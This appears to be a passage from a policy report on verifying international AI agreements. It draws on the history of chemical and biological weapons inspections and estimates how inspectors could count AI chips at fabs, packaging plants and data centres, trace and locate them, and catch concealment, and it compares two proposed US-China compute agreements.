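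The reductions in the chance of detection compound when an owner uses several techniques at once. If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of entering the right building, and their blinded instrument would then detect the forbidden chemical 80 per cent of the time, their overall chance of finding it is 20 per cent. The techniques may protect the owner's secrets, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the chemical is absent.

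### Visits to biological plants

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or one of its allies may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed for access, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Soviet institutes. They saw large fermenters and aerosol test chambers that did not fit the peaceful research their hosts described, but the hosts denied making weapons. Soviet experts visited four American sites that December. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the Soviet programme.

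In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other, with sampling, interviews and recording allowed. American and British teams went to Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Because the visits were reciprocal, private companies had to receive foreign officials so that Western governments could see Russian state laboratories. One of the American sites was a Pfizer plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The visits left many American drug companies more hostile to inspection. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, the ones that most worried Britain and the United States, and the visits stopped.

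Several countries tested inspections on their own industries. Canada and the Netherlands carried out a joint trial at a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran practice inspections at commercial and government sites. British officials concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. The trials were a weaker test of whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were cooperating.

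Civilian plants are harder to inspect for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A vaccine plant may have a legitimate reason to grow a dangerous microbe, so finding it there may prove nothing. Inspectors can't rely on quantities either, because microbes multiply and a state can regrow a destroyed stock from a tiny sample. In Iraq, UNSCOM got around this by tracing imports of growth media, but it had years to do so and foreign suppliers who were willing to share their records.

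Sampling also threatens companies more when it could expose a production strain, the microbe a company has bred or engineered to make its product. A competitor who obtains the strain can grow more of it, while one who obtains a chemical still has to work out how to make it cheaply. The American drug makers' trade association objected to routine visits partly for this reason. It also feared that an investigation would damage a firm's reputation even if inspectors found nothing. Supporters of inspection answered that drug companies already admitted government safety inspectors. But those inspectors work for a regulator under a law that punishes leaks, while a foreign inspector might go home to a country with a rival industry.

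### The protocol of 2001

Parties to the biological convention agreed at a conference in 1994 to negotiate stronger measures. Germany had submitted a *Proposal for a mandate for an Ad-Hoc Working Group on Verification* (1994) to the conference for the European Union. By spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft protocol. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence programmes and certain other biological sites. A new organisation would make short visits to declared sites chosen at random, and could investigate a suspected violation at a party's request. The host would decide how much the visitors saw on the random visits.

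On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. The American government argued that the protocol would not help catch violators, because suspicious activity was too easy to hide or explain. It also thought the visits would put company secrets and American biodefence work at risk, and that the protocol might weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. The negotiations collapsed because they required consensus.

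The protocol's supporters, who included many American allies, thought declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to run, since a state would have to keep a false story consistent for many years and in front of visiting experts. They had never expected the visits to prove that a country had no weapons. They also argued that the draft already let hosts protect their secrets, and that a weak system was better than none because it could improve with experience.

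The two American complaints conflicted. American negotiators and drug companies had themselves pressed for limits on the visits, and every limit that protected a secret also reduced the chance of catching a violation. The objection may still be valid, because if visitors need to see the production strain to judge the plant, and the owner cannot safely show it, there may be no acceptable level of access that also provides good evidence. Inspection was easier under the chemical convention because inspectors could often test for a listed substance with an instrument that revealed little else.

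But the American case was a stronger argument against describing the protocol as verification than against adopting it. Inspectors had exposed al-Hakam by comparing declarations with other records, and the protocol would have given them more declarations to compare. The parties returned to the question in 2022, when they set up a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification.

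## Counting AI chips where they are made

The argument for inspecting AI hardware rests first on the premise that inspectors can count the AI chips that come out of the plants. AI chips are easier to account for than microbes or nerve agents because they do not multiply, cannot be flushed out of a vessel between batches, and can each carry a serial number. But they are small, they come from plants that also make chips for phones and laptops, and many of the processors a plant starts making do not work. How well inspectors can count AI chips depends largely on which stage of production they watch.

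### From blank wafer to finished chip

A chip plant, or fab, starts with blank silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and takes about three months to build circuits on them. Lithography machines print each layer by projecting light from a patterned template called a mask. The plant's software logs every wafer at every step. Wafers travel between machines in sealed pods, so an inspector would learn more from the logs than from walking the factory floor.

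An inspector also could not stop the line to count the wafers. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from tampering, points out that owners have to keep an advanced fab running, at about 40,000 wafers a month, because they cannot readily stop and restart many of the processes. If each wafer takes three months, such a plant would have about 120,000 wafers in progress at any time.

Each processor on a finished wafer is called a die. Machines touch every die with fine probes and record which ones work. The share of dies that work is the plant's yield.

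Memory companies separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of thin memory dies wired together vertically. TSMC uses an advanced packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

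Inspectors would have something to count at each stage:

| Stage | What inspectors could count | Records that would confirm it | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | Wafers started and finished, by product | Purchases of blank wafers, machine logs, customers' orders | Process recipes, each customer's volumes |
| Wafer test | Dies that pass and dies that fail | Test results for each wafer, scrap records | Yield, and where defects occur |
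| High-bandwidth memory | Finished stacks | Memory makers' deliveries, packaging plants' receipts | Customers' orders, hints about unreleased chips |
| Advanced packaging | Dies and stacks going in, finished chips coming out | Interposer purchases, final test logs | Package designs, sales volumes |

Most of these counts are less intrusive than an inspection of a chemical plant. An inspector can count wafers without learning the temperatures and gases a chip plant uses. Yield is the exception, because a rival who knew it could work out what the plant's chips cost to make.

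Outsiders can also check declared totals against company accounts. Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many advanced wafers the company made. It then uses each AI chip's specifications to convert estimated sales into the wafers, packaging and memory required, allowing for unsold stock and the months between manufacture and sale. A large gap between such an estimate and a plant's declaration would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates leave out the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

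### Who makes leading AI chips

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips, but rely on TSMC and a few memory companies to make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of 2025, suggests that production is even more concentrated. Most AI chips at the time were made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run.

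The list of sites is getting longer. TSMC was due to break ground on another fab in Arizona on 4 December 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). TSMC also plans to double its CoWoS packaging capacity by 2028, from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). In the meantime, chip designers are turning to other firms, including Amkor and UMC. Intel offers a rival packaging method, and TSMC's packaging partners are expanding, as Wang reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

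Inspectors would have to add each new packaging plant to their list before it opened. They should get some warning from equipment suppliers' order books, which would show orders for a new line well before it could make anything. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

China has a separate and much smaller supply chain. Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, produces processors for Huawei. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027. One version should be ready in the first quarter, three quarters earlier than planned, according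 to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Huawei's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to trace. In November 2026, Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, although no Chinese company was yet making it in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

### Hiding chips behind a false yield

A plant could declare its wafers honestly and still hide chips by understating its yield. Suppose a fab makes processors of 814 square millimetres, the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. By area alone, 86 of them would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, but rectangular dies leave gaps around a circular edge. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, engineers often use the approximation

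dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

which gives about 63. A plant that finishes 10,000 wafers a month therefore produces about 630,000 dies, working or not.

| Yield | Good dies a month | Failed dies a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 378,000 | 252,000 |
| 80% | 504,000 | 126,000 |

If the plant's true yield were 80 per cent and it declared 60, it could hide about 126,000 good dies a month, or 1.5 million a year. The false figure would not look odd, because yields vary between products. They also tend to rise as a plant gains experience, so a figure that was accurate when declared might be badly out of date a year later.

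Inspectors could test the declared yield by picking ten finished wafers at random and watching the plant test them. They would expect about 504 good dies at the true yield and 378 at the declared one, a difference too large to be chance. But the plant's own engineers write the test program, and they could set it to fail good dies. Even if the plant is honest, it can be unclear which dies to count as good, because chip makers often switch off a faulty part of a processor and sell the rest. A die that fails the test for the best product may still be usable for AI.

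Counting the scrap would help with both problems. A plant that declared a 60 per cent yield should be able to show inspectors 252,000 failed dies. If it had secretly removed 126,000 good dies and listed them as failures, its scrap bins would be 126,000 short. This applies the IAEA's material balance to dies. The draft treaty treats a broken finished chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction, and this rule could extend to dies.

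### Checking against memory and packaging

A bare die is not much use for AI until someone packages it with memory, so inspectors can also count packaged chips and memory stacks. If each chip needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 126,000 hidden chips a month need 630,000 extra stacks. The fab can't hide these stacks by altering only its own records, because another company made them and recorded the sale, usually in another country. To hide the chips, the fab's owner would also need a memory maker to falsify its records, or an undeclared source of memory.

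Packaging leaves much less room for a false yield. TSMC's CoWoS packaging succeeds more than 98 per cent of the time, as Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). If 378,000 good dies went into a packaging plant, the plant could falsely report at most about 2 per cent of them, or some 7,600 chips, as failures without looking suspicious. That is about one-seventeenth of the number a false yield at the fab could hide. The plant could also keep its rejected packages for inspectors to count.

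Neither check is complete. The packaging count covers only the dies that reach a declared packaging plant, so a state might send hidden dies to an undeclared one. If each interposer wafer holds 30 chips, packaging 126,000 chips a month would take 4,200 wafers, about 3 per cent of TSMC's expected packaging capacity at the end of 2026. The state would have to equip and staff a factory for this, though a modest one by TSMC's standards.

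A country could also store bare dies and package them after leaving the agreement, much as a party to START could have stockpiled missiles for fixed silos. Until then, the packaging and memory counts would show nothing wrong, so inspectors would still need to count wafers and scrap at the fab, even though a count at packaging is more accurate.

### What inspectors would do at a fab

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips they make and what kind. Inspectors would look first at the equipment, because a plant with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can make the most advanced chips. The floor area and the number of lithography machines would give an upper limit on output. Inspectors could take sample chips, some of them halfway through production, to check that they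 had any features the agreement required. The paper also suggests that inspectors might stay at a plant permanently.

Inspectors could quickly estimate a plant's maximum output from its equipment, but the limit would be loose. Suppose each machine prints 150 layers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time, and each wafer needs 20 of those layers. Over a 720-hour month, one machine could handle 150 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 20 = 4,320 wafers, and ten could handle 43,200. If the plant declared 30,000, the difference would be 13,200 wafers, enough for about 665,000 good dies of the large size in the yield example, at an 80 per cent yield. Inspectors could use the limit to catch an absurd declaration, but they would need the plant's logs to check a plausible one.

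SMIC makes advanced processors without EUV machines by printing a layer in several passes with older machines. Inspectors there would have to calculate output differently, allowing for more passes per wafer and probably a lower yield.

The paper names concealing manufacturing capacity as one way to evade fab inspections. This would be difficult inside a declared plant, because lithography machines are huge and need a lot of power and clean space. Counting chips at declared fabs cannot solve the separate problem of a hidden plant elsewhere.

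Other proposals differ mainly in what inspectors would enforce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could hold a fab to a maximum number of chips or to a list of authorised designs. It also suggests shutting some fabs down and confirming the shutdowns with satellite images and electricity readings. This check should be fairly reliable because fabs are hard to stop and restart.

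The draft treaty would monitor production from the fabrication of processors and HBM through to final assembly, and would halt AI chip production at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. Its governing council could also cap total output. The treaty is weakest on plants that give up AI chips for other work. International officials would oversee the conversion, and monitoring would end if they were satisfied. But a fab can make phone processors and AI processors on the same machines. Like the German fuse machines, a converted fab would be easy to convert back, so inspectors ought to keep visiting.

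### Counting chips and checking their design

To verify a limit on output, inspectors only need to count the chips. Some proposed agreements would also rely on features built into each chip, such as reporting its location or blocking unlicensed work. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the plant had built the agreed design, which is much harder than counting chips.

*SCARF* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can alter a chip design by adding, removing or replacing circuitry. Any of these changes could produce a chip that works normally and has the right serial number but does not respond to a command to report its location. The designer might not know, since most chip designers own no fabs and have to trust the manufacturer. Other companies in the supply chain might also help the manufacturer. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American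 standards agency NIST, examines how such collusion increases the threat.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) sets out the possible attacks from design to manufacture and compares the defences. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do most harm. Neutral third parties would do the verification, and companies would share production data in ways that protected their secrets.

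One possible layer of protection, described in *T-TER*, is to surround a chip's most sensitive wires with guard wires, so that an attacker cannot attach anything to the sensitive wires without disturbing the guards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rival governments could also review each other's chip designs and test the finished chips.

Inspectors could also take sample chips apart. If a plant had altered 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. They would then have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors. Because the examination destroys the chip, they might struggle to prove to others that they had not invented the finding. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion among engineers, raises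 this problem without settling on a solution. Inspectors who wanted to accuse a government would probably have to keep several untouched chips from the same batch for others to examine.

For now, an agreement would be more reliable if it was based on counting chips rather than on features inside them, because a government could alter its chips' reporting circuits without changing how many chips it has.

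### American access to chip plants in China

No arms control agreement has had foreign inspectors count chips at a fab. The nearest precedent is an American export programme that since 2007 has let approved factories abroad, called validated end-users, receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. A committee drawn from several departments chooses the factories, and each approval covers particular sites and goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). In return, a factory must agree to let American officials carry out on-site reviews to check that it is keeping to the conditions.

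Several foreign-owned fabs in China had this status, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the list of items that Samsung and SK Hynix could receive there. By then the United States was restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, so the companies had a strong reason to accept the conditions.

There seems to be no public record of American officials using their right of review at these fabs. The programme therefore shows that large chip makers will agree to inspection if their equipment supply depends on it, but provides little evidence of how an inspection would go. The companies' consent might not have been enough, since foreign officials normally need the host government's permission to inspect sites on its territory.

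The reviews also had a narrower purpose than an arms inspection. An official could check imported machines against a list without learning how many chips left the building. The Korean plants made ordinary memory, not AI processors.

The United States removed the Samsung and SK Hynix plants from the programme on 31 December 2025, along with a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC announced that its Nanjing fab would lose its status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a commercial reason in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), calling the arrangement a loophole and saying that the companies would now be on a par with their competitors.

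Officials expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. They then suggested a "site license" that companies would renew annually, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government considers annual permits for Samsung and SK hynix*. The day before the old status expired, Samsung and SK hynix received licences to ship equipment to their Chinese plants throughout 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reports.

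An annual licence gives the American government useful leverage, because it can refuse equipment each year. But the right to visit had depended on a favour that one government could withdraw, and that government withdrew it for reasons unrelated to anything an inspector had found. The United States also has little similar to offer the fabs that make Huawei's processors, because its export controls exist largely to keep advanced equipment away from them.

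### Ways around the count

A state could get round a limit that covered only the newest chips by making large numbers of older chips on older production lines, which are far more common than advanced lines. Wasil and colleagues list older chips among the ways to evade customs checks. If an older chip did a tenth of the work of a new one, replacing 100,000 new chips would take a million older ones and much more electricity and cabling, which would be expensive but not impossible for a government.

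An agreement could deal with this by limiting computing power instead of the number of chips. The draft treaty already measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", so ten slow chips can count as one fast one. Inspectors would still have to visit the older plants. Their list of plants would also need to grow, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate cited in the draft. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,700 after three years.

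A more immediate problem is that a plant can switch between products. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI. Most of what an inspector saw at an advanced fab would therefore be for phones, laptops and other products. TSMC also shifts capacity between customers as orders change, and recently gave Amazon's chip designers more of its three-nanometre production, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. A plant that starts 40,000 wafers a month could make about 100,000 undeclared good dies by labelling 2,000 of those wafers as phone processors when they carried large AI dies.

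Inspectors could easily spot that lie. A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres but only 63 of the AI dies, so an inspector could tell the two apart from the grid of dies without studying the circuits. A manufacturer could cheat by building AI chips from several smaller dies, but it would still have to package them with HBM. AI chips take up nearly all of the world's CoWoS capacity, so inspectors at a packaging plant would have few other products to sort through.

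The most serious objection is that a Chinese supply chain is growing, though its output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei's output is roughly 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should widen to nine times, which would put Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

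A small share of the world's output may still be enough for a violation, because the danger, according to the draft treaty, depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. China also wants to make far more chips. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for the grid to use 80 per cent domestic chips, although limited chip production could delay the project.

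A purely Chinese supply chain would also weaken the best check on a false yield. For an Nvidia chip, the memory records come from companies in South Korea or the United States and the packaging records mostly from Taiwan, so the fab's owner could not easily make them all match a false figure. If one government had authority over the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant, it could order all three to falsify their records to match. Inspectors would then have to count at each plant themselves, and for Huawei's chips they would first have to find out who makes the memory.

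## Tracing AI chips and counting them in data centres

Inspectors who counted every chip leaving the packaging plants would still miss the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips already in the world. When Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in 2024, they knew of no central record of where these chips were. An agreement would therefore need an initial inventory and a way to keep it accurate as owners sell, move, break and scrap their chips.

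### Finding the chips already sold

The makers' sales records are the obvious place to start, because Nvidia and its rivals know who first bought each chip. That buyer is often a server maker or a reseller, so investigators would have to follow the invoices to the building where the chip ended up. Meanwhile governments would order everyone holding AI chips to declare how many they had, of what type and where. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and compare the totals:

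unexplained chips = chips delivered − chips sent abroad − chips destroyed − chips found

Suppose sales records show that a country received 1,000,000 chips. Its companies can prove that they re-exported 30,000 and destroyed 10,000, and inspectors find 940,000. That leaves 20,000 unexplained. Some may be clerical errors, since a 1 per cent mistake in the sales total would account for 10,000. Others may be in a forgotten warehouse or a secret data centre. Investigators could reduce the figure because each unexplained chip has a serial number and a last known owner they can question, whereas inspectors had no such leads for Iran's missing centrifuge rotors.

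The inventory would also have to cover the countries that chips pass through. If a company in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips and smuggled them to China, the Chinese totals would still balance, and the shortfall would appear in Malaysia's.

Public information would be a poor substitute for sales records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large AI computing systems worldwide and estimated that they held only 10 to 20 per cent of total capacity.

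Estimates differ on how many chips would stay missing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a Chinese-American agreement called Plan A. It thinks the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records should lead to the rest. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Scher and Thiergart expected only that a determined effort could find "a significant fraction", and thought it might be quite difficult at first.

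Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both governments would still have to trust the opening declarations. This objection is weakest where the seller and the owner answer to different governments. For example, China's declarations can be checked against an American company's records of sales to China. But the American government has authority over Nvidia and most of its largest customers, and the Chinese government has authority over Huawei and its customers. Each government could alter the sales records and the declarations to match. Taiwanese packaging records would help China check how many chips Nvidia had made, but not where they had gone.

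Starting early would make the inventory easier. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments track the resale of chips before any agreement exists. They also suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, so that inspectors have fewer places to visit.

### Keeping the list accurate

Once inspectors have an inventory, a registry can record each chip's owner and location. Every sale or move would require a transfer report, much as the parties to START gave notice when a missile changed bases. The sender could report the chips' serial numbers and destination before shipping them, and the recipient could confirm their arrival. If no confirmation came within a few days, inspectors would know which chips to look for and who had them last.

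Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. They assume political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks, and describe their assumptions as very optimistic. They also suggest registering data centres that have no AI chips but could take them. A threshold of one megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would add between a few thousand and tens of thousands of buildings.

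A registry depends on identifying each chip reliably. A printed serial number is easy to fake, because someone can peel off the label and put it on something else. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is more reliable. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the matching public key, which the maker recorded at the factory. The number is different each time, so nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.

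The H100 already has a key of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against a government with the chip in its own laboratory. If its engineers extracted the key, they could load it into a cheap device that responded in the chip's place after the chip had been moved elsewhere.

Seals and cameras would make such a substitution harder, though technicians would have to break a server's seal for every repair. Cameras pointed at the racks could show whether anyone had removed a server or swapped a chip. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would probably want to install their own. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitoring system that would not depend on seals or hardware keys alone. Guards, access controls and inspections would have to ensure that the equipment was correctly installed and wired.

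Engineers could also seal a chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroyed the chip if someone forced it open. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one to three years to develop and fit to existing chips. Nobody would need to know the location of a chip that reliably enforced the rules, because it would not run forbidden work anywhere. But each government would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret way around the rules.

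### Checking location by signal delay

A chip with a secure key could also show roughly where it was. A trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds proves that the chip is no farther away than

distance ≤ 300,000 kilometres per second × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a reply in two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, and signing the reply takes time, so a chip may seem somewhat farther away than it is even if the owner adds no delay. Satellite positioning is less suitable, because an owner can feed the receiver a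 false signal.

Locating a chip by how long it takes to reply over the internet works better for export controls than for an agreement between the United States and China. The delay can show an export officer whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. An inspector checking China would need to know whether a chip declared at one building near Shanghai had been moved to another 30 kilometres away. That move might change the reply time by only 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network traffic could hide. Chips in a data centre cut off from the internet for security could not reply at all.

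Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks of this kind would take two to four years to set up. Physical counts need no new technology, but they require far more access.

### A visit to a data centre

On a first visit, inspectors could follow the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design before its contents. The operator would supply a building plan and a list of the chips in each room. Inspectors would then walk through the building with the plan, looking for rooms, power lines and cooling equipment that it did not show.

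Inspectors could compare the electricity a data centre draws with the number of chips it declares. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip with its supporting equipment. If a site that declared 100,000 H100s drew 143 megawatts, the extra 13 megawatts could be powering 10,000 undeclared chips. The comparison is much less useful where old and new chips share a building, or where ordinary computers use some of the power. A low reading is also weak evidence that chips are missing, since the operator can say that some machines were idle.

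Next comes the count. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so 100,000 of them would fill 12,500 servers. A small team could count the servers in a few days, but a server's case does not show whether it contains working chips. The inspectors would therefore open a random sample, read the chips' identifiers and test that they were genuine. The IAEA's sampling rule gives the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing or fake:

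| Missing or fake chips among 100,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 100 | 2,951 |
| 10 | 25,887 |

If each check took ten minutes, one team could do 299 checks in about 50 hours, but would need about two years of 40-hour weeks to do 25,887. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, but at any realistic figure, 299 checks would be a routine visit and 25,887 an enormous one.

Inspectors gain less from checking all eight chips in each server they open if a cheat takes whole servers. The loss of 1,000 chips would then affect only 125 of the 12,500 servers, and inspectors would have to open 296 servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 125.

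For a whole country, the number of checks needed is roughly three times the number of declared chips, divided by the smallest loss that inspectors must be able to detect. Finding a loss of 1,000 chips among five million would take about 15,000 checks, however many buildings the chips were in. If the agreement kept that threshold fixed while countries bought more chips, inspectors would have to do more checks every year.

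Random sampling also works only if chips stay in place during the inspection. If inspectors visited one data centre on Monday and another on Thursday, the owner could truck servers from the first to cover a shortage at the second. The agreement could forbid transfers during an inspection, and inspectors could compare identifiers across sites to avoid counting the same chip twice.

Before leaving, the team would install cameras and perhaps take over monitoring of the entrances. Scher and Thiergart cite portal monitoring under the START treaty as a precedent. Traffic at a data centre would be harder to check than at Votkinsk, because a person can carry an AI chip and technicians regularly replace broken ones. If 3 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each year, there would be a legitimate reason to remove 3,000 of them. Inspectors would need to follow those chips to the repair shop or see them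 destroyed.

Inspectors would also have to make repeat visits. Unlike diverted uranium, chips need no further processing and can be working again soon after someone installs them in another data centre, so yearly visits would be too infrequent unless cameras covered the months between.

The number of inspectors would depend largely on how far both sides trusted the cameras. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above ten megawatts, many of them without AI chips. If each needed the 11 days a year that the IAEA spends at an average site, about 15 inspectors would be in the field on a typical day. If each needed 30 resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did, the total would be 15,000. Adding smaller sites would raise both figures.

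The cost to the industry is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent", and its author expects falling prices to quickly outweigh the increase. He compares the rules with American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison is useful for judging the paperwork, but pharmacies do not have to admit inspectors from a rival power.

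### What export controls have shown

The closest existing practice is the American end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, made more than a thousand checks a year in 2022 and 2023. These covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and BIS had only about a dozen officers posted abroad. China's commerce ministry must also agree to each visit there, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

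Smuggling cases suggest how buyers get round the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. According to the department, members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

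In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to a server maker with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. If so, inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. A signed reply from the chip, or a short test of its computing speed, would have exposed the dummies.

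These cases do not show how much smuggling goes undetected, since they include only people investigators caught. They also involve companies and criminal networks, whereas a government that wanted to hide chips could forge customs records as well as labels.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, judges that BIS has too few resources for the job, and that even the $450 million requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. It therefore favours methods in which private companies do much of the work. An exporter could check its own customers, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Independent auditors should be more reliable, provided the exporter does not choose them, because an exporter might not want to discover that a large customer was a smuggler.

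American policy has changed repeatedly. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the Biden administration issued rules in January 2025 that would have required data-centre companies to report regularly where in the world they had deployed advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded them that May, and in January 2026 it set its own conditions for selling certain chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and certify that the chips will be physically secure. An independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the maker says. Officials can learn a good deal about the buyers this way, but the conditions do not require anyone to go and count the chips after the sale.

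Members of Congress proposed a more direct check in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require exporters, within six months of its becoming law, to equip advanced chips with a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. For the reasons above, these location checks could reveal that a chip had crossed a border, but would be much less help in checking the number of chips in a data centre.

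### Two designs for an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would gather AI chips into monitored sites. Plan A would do the same. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040* and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two proposals differ mainly in what the chips would be used for once inspectors have found them.

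| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Let AI improve under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Existing chips | Monitored sites, with at most 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else | Licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other country can audit |
| New chips | Tracked from the plant | Sold only to licensed buyers, with auditors at the factories |
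| Control | A council led by the United States and China | Joint American and Chinese regulation, with other countries joining later |

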